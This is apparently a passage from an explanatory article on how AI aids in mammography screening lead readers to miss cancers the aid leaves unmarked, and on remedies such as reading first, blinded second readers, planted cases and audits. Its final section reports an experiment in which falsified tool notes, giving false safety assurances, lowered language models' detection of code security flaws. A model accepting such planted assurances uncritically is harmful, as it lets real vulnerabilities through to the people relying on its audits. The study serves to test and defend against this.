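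The false alarms don't fit this explanation well, though. If volunteers trusted late boxes that much, they should also have called more normal images cancerous when a box appeared on them, and they didn't.

Kunar recommends reading first as the default in all clinical settings. The rise in misses on correctly marked cancers is a reason for caution, because a good aid marks most cancers correctly. Reading first raised the volunteers' miss rate by 5 percentage points on those cancers and lowered it by roughly 15 to 27 points on the others. With changes of that size, it would reduce total misses only if the aid correctly marked fewer than about 75% to 85% of cancers. In four of the five Transpara studies that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, the AI flagged 88% to 92% of cancers.

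Radiologists may do better than students who glanced at each late box for half a second. Kunar thinks the students may have stuck to their first answer when a box contradicted it. She advises clinics to make sure readers consider every late mark, perhaps by referring such cases to another person, which would reduce the loss but add work.

### Do readers keep to the order?

The experiment enforced the order by showing no box until the volunteer had answered. In a clinic, the benefit of reading first also depends on how thoroughly the reader searches before the marks appear. Kunar cites a 2019 eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman in which people looked at less of the image before the CAD marks appeared than when no marks were coming. Readers may search less because they expect a second check, which weakens the FDA's reasoning about Second Look.

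Kunar argues that the lower overall miss rate is evidence against this "safety-net" objection. But the experiment had no condition without boxes, so it can't show whether the volunteers' first search was as thorough as an unaided one.

Requiring people to answer before they see the aid's marks does not ensure that they search the image first. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, about 14% of responses came within a fifth of a second, too fast for anyone to have searched a mammogram. Kunar then urged the next group to search thoroughly, and very few of their responses were that fast. Radiologists have more at stake than students in a two-hour session, but a busy radiologist could also learn to click "normal" just to bring up the marks. Kunar has no data on how often clinicians search before they view the marks.

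Making a careful decision before seeing the AI's answer doesn't guarantee independence afterwards. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared two ways for physicians to use PULSE, an AI agent that suggests diagnoses. Physicians who made their own diagnosis first agreed with the AI more in the end than those who used it throughout, who were no less accurate. Some of the extra agreement came from physicians adopting correct suggestions, so it was not all harmful. Diagnosis is also a different task from searching an image.

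Making the marks optional is a weaker version of the same remedy. In Kunar's earlier experiment, 19 volunteers could ask to see any box after their first answer, but did so on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes were there from the start, but their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. The extra misses came mainly from cancers with a correct box that the volunteers never asked to see. When the box was absent or misplaced, the miss rate did not differ significantly, so making the boxes optional did not measurably reduce omission errors.

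Few studies of current AI have had readers examine the images before seeing the AI's results. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of AI for lung screening with CT scans, found eight studies of AI-assisted reading, seven of which used the AI concurrently. In 2025, the Transpara eye-tracking team was comparing AI results shown when a case opens with results shown on request, according to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*.

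The same team was developing ways to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that a viewer could offer its results only when they are likely to help. An image with no marks could then mean that the AI had found nothing or that the viewer had withheld its result, and the reader would need to know which.

Delay can also harm patients who need urgent treatment. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends hiding an AI's prediction until the user has entered a decision. But three participants in the research said that a warning of high risk should appear immediately in cases such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One compromise would be to show warnings immediately and hold back only reassuring predictions. The viewer in the PRAIM study did roughly the opposite, showing the "normal" tag in advance and holding back the alerts.

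### Marking more, or marking differently

An aid misses fewer cancers if its makers lower the level of suspicion needed for a mark. Taib and colleagues want manufacturers to choose software and cut-offs that leave as few cancers unmarked as possible, because readers can dismiss false marks. But they also said, as quoted by AuntMinnie, that this should not increase the number of marks. In their study, readers took a median of 25 seconds over cases with no marks and 34 seconds over cases with four or more.

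For any given program, these two requests conflict, because lowering the cut-off never reduces the number of marks. Only better software can satisfy both. The experiment also used only one cut-off, so it did not test the effect of changing it. The reading times come from different cases, and an image with four suspicious areas would probably take longer to read even without marks.

The table gives a rough idea of the trade-off in the imaginary screening programme of 10,000 women if its software uses a lower cut-off and marks 98% of the cancers instead of 90%. It again assumes that the reader responds ideally to the marks and to their absence.

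| | Aid marks 90% of cancers | Aid marks 98% of cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy women marked | 1,988 | about 4,700 |
| Cancers left unmarked | 6 | 1.2 |
| Unmarked cancers the reader misses | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Marked cancers the reader misses | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| All cancers missed | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Healthy women recalled | 791 | about 1,020 |

The lower cut-off prevents most of the misses on unmarked cancers, but the reader misses more cancers overall, so a study that counted only omission errors would show an improvement where there was none. Total misses rise because nearly half of all healthy women also get a mark. This makes a mark weak evidence of cancer, and even an ideal reader has to dismiss more marked cancers.

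Lowering the cut-off makes sense for readers who rely far too much on the absence of a mark and barely search unmarked images. At the extreme, readers who passed every unmarked case without looking would miss 9.0 cancers with the original cut-off and 7.9 with the lower one. But lowering it can do harm if readers already give the absence of a mark about the right weight.

Reading time is a smaller concern. If reading took nine seconds longer for each of the 2,700 or so newly marked healthy women, the programme would need about seven more hours of reading per 10,000 women. Showing a score beside each mark could also reduce the harm from the extra marks, because readers could then give low-scoring marks less weight.

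The Rhode Island chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, changed the display but not the AI's verdicts. With the changed display, radiologists missed fewer of the wrongly labelled cancers, though practice may explain that drop. They also found more of the correctly labelled cancers when a box showed the suspicious area. Mammography software already shows readers where to look, so this change is more useful for tools that give only a verdict.

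### A second reader who cannot see the marks

A missing mark cannot influence a reader who never sees the aid's output. If one reader in each pair is blinded in this way, that reader can still find cancers that the other misses because the aid did not mark them. The blinded reader makes a complete search and records a separate decision, unlike the co-pilots in Skitka's experiment, who did little to prevent omission errors.

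The results from Taib and colleagues suggest how much it might help to have one of two readers work without the AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader missed 61% when using the AI and 29% without it. If two readers' errors were unrelated, a pair who both used the AI would miss 37% of these cancers (61% × 61%), while a pair with one reader blinded to the AI would miss 18% (61% × 29%). Some cancers are hard for everyone, so both pairs would miss more than this.

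Other evidence is also indirect. Kunar describes earlier work from the same laboratory in which pairs of people missed fewer cancers when they read independently, because reading this way offset people's usual reluctance to report rare targets. Those pairs had no aid. The second readers in the study by Sossavi and colleagues could see the first reader's boxes, so they were not blinded. A proper test would have two groups of second readers check the same cases, show the first reader's results to only one group, and compare how many of the cancers missed by the first reader each group found.

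Readers who are blinded to the aid's results may still learn them later. When two readers disagree, most programmes settle the case through discussion or a third opinion, and a cancer can be dismissed at that stage because the aid did not flag it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which the radiologists saw the software's results at consensus meetings. The researchers acknowledge that the score may have biased decisions at the meetings, and that what readers learned there may have affected their later readings.

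The main drawback is the extra reading, which would undo the 44% reduction in reading in MASAI. Limiting the second reading to unmarked cases would not help much, because the aid leaves about 80% of cases unmarked in the imaginary programme. Readers would also no longer be blinded to the aid's output if they knew that their worklist contained only unmarked cases.

Some programmes could replace one reader with AI and hide its results from the other, as ScreenTrustCAD did. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues list this as one of three ways to use AI, and think that showing the results during reading influences the radiologist most. Hiding them prevents omission errors in the strict sense, but then only one person searches each mammogram, and the AI can't make up for what that person misses if it marks nothing.

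### Planted cases and local audits

A programme could also slip old mammograms with known cancers that the software had left unmarked into readers' ordinary work, and tell them afterwards which ones they had missed. This would repeatedly give readers, throughout the year, the experience of failure and the feedback that seemed to help Bahner and colleagues' engineering students. The proposal is based on those students' results, but Bahner and colleagues did not test it as a remedy for omission errors.

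Planting cases is practical, at least on a small scale. Kunar cites a 2013 study by Evans and colleagues that inserted a mammogram with a known cancer into clinical reading, where trained readers missed the cancer 30% of the time. The study measured how often people miss rare cancers but did not test whether planted cases make readers more careful.

The number of planted cases affects how readers treat unmarked images. Suppose a reader in the imaginary programme reads 5,000 mammograms a year. About 30 of the women have cancer, and the aid leaves roughly 4,000 cases unmarked, including three of the cancers. One planted case a week would raise the number of unmarked cancers from three to 55, or from one in 1,300 unmarked cases to about one in 70. The reader would have good reason to search those images harder, but also to become more suspicious of healthy women. Staff would need to make sure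 that no planted case led to a letter to a real patient.

Audits deal with a different problem, an aid that gets worse without anyone noticing. In her editorial on the Taib study, which Hall quotes, Clauser proposes that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own population. She considers this the most reliable solution. Neither Hall nor AuntMinnie reports any test of whether such audits reduce missed cancers.

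An audit needs to include many cancers to detect a decline in an aid's sensitivity. If sensitivity dropped from 90% to 80%, a hospital would need about 85 cancers for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. At a prevalence of 0.6%, it would have to screen about 14,000 women to find that many. Detecting a drop to 85% would require more than 300 cancers.

Staff can run a stored collection of images through each new version of the AI before readers use it, without waiting for new cases. An audit of recent cancers can reveal a problem caused by a new X-ray machine, which old images can't, but it will leave out any cancer that both the reader and the AI missed and that no one has diagnosed since.

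An audit also does not directly help a reader who relies too much on an aid whose performance has not declined. It can help indirectly by identifying the kinds of cancer the aid misses, such as the large lung masses in the Sheffield study, so that readers know what to look for themselves.

### Checking the aid's assurances

One remedy is to check an aid's "normal" label before anyone relies on it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this kind of remedy on language models instead of people. The models had to decide whether pieces of code had a security flaw. Their aid was a program that inspects code without running it and lists the risky operations and the safety checks that protect them.

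The researchers used 916 pairs of functions (short sections of code), each pair containing a flawed version and a repaired one. For some of them, they falsified the aid's notes, adding either a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that an existing check did not protect the code.

False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, and the drop was significant in five of the 11 model configurations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. For one model, deepseek-chat, they raised accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. When the researchers asked this model to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could usually detect both kinds of error, but in ordinary audits it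 disputed false assurances much less often.

Liu and Gao found the 19-point drop by comparing false assurances with true notes on the same code, and the true notes included a warning about the operation in question. The models given false assurances were therefore both wrongly reassured and missing a correct warning, so the drop does not show that a false assurance is worse than having no aid.

In another test, closer to the case where an aid flags nothing, they removed all the assurances from the notes. The notes still listed the risky operation but did not flag a problem with it, and detection did not improve. This suggests that losing the warning may have caused much of the harm, though the test used only 83 flawed functions.

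Instructions in the model's prompt did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims that still needed checking raised detection from 64% to 82% on those 83 functions. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.30). Having the model judge the code before it saw any notes, the closest equivalent of reading first, also did little against false assurances.

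Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. The model first compared each note with the code, then judged the code with the refuted notes listed as contradicted. On new functions with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002), with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, Alibaba's qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84%, which was not significant (p = 0.13). The procedure doubles the number of model runs.

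Part of the benefit probably comes from turning a reassurance into a warning. On the same functions, deepseek-chat detected about 60% of the flaws when the notes were true, and at least as many when the check had exposed a false assurance. In development tests, hiding the refuted claims helped only about half as much as showing them.

Unlike people, language models don't get tired or have patients waiting. Liu and Gao's notes also gave explicit assurances, which differ from silence, and they pointed to particular lines of code, so the model had specific places to check. Someone checking a mammogram with no marks, or one labelled "normal", has to search the whole image again.
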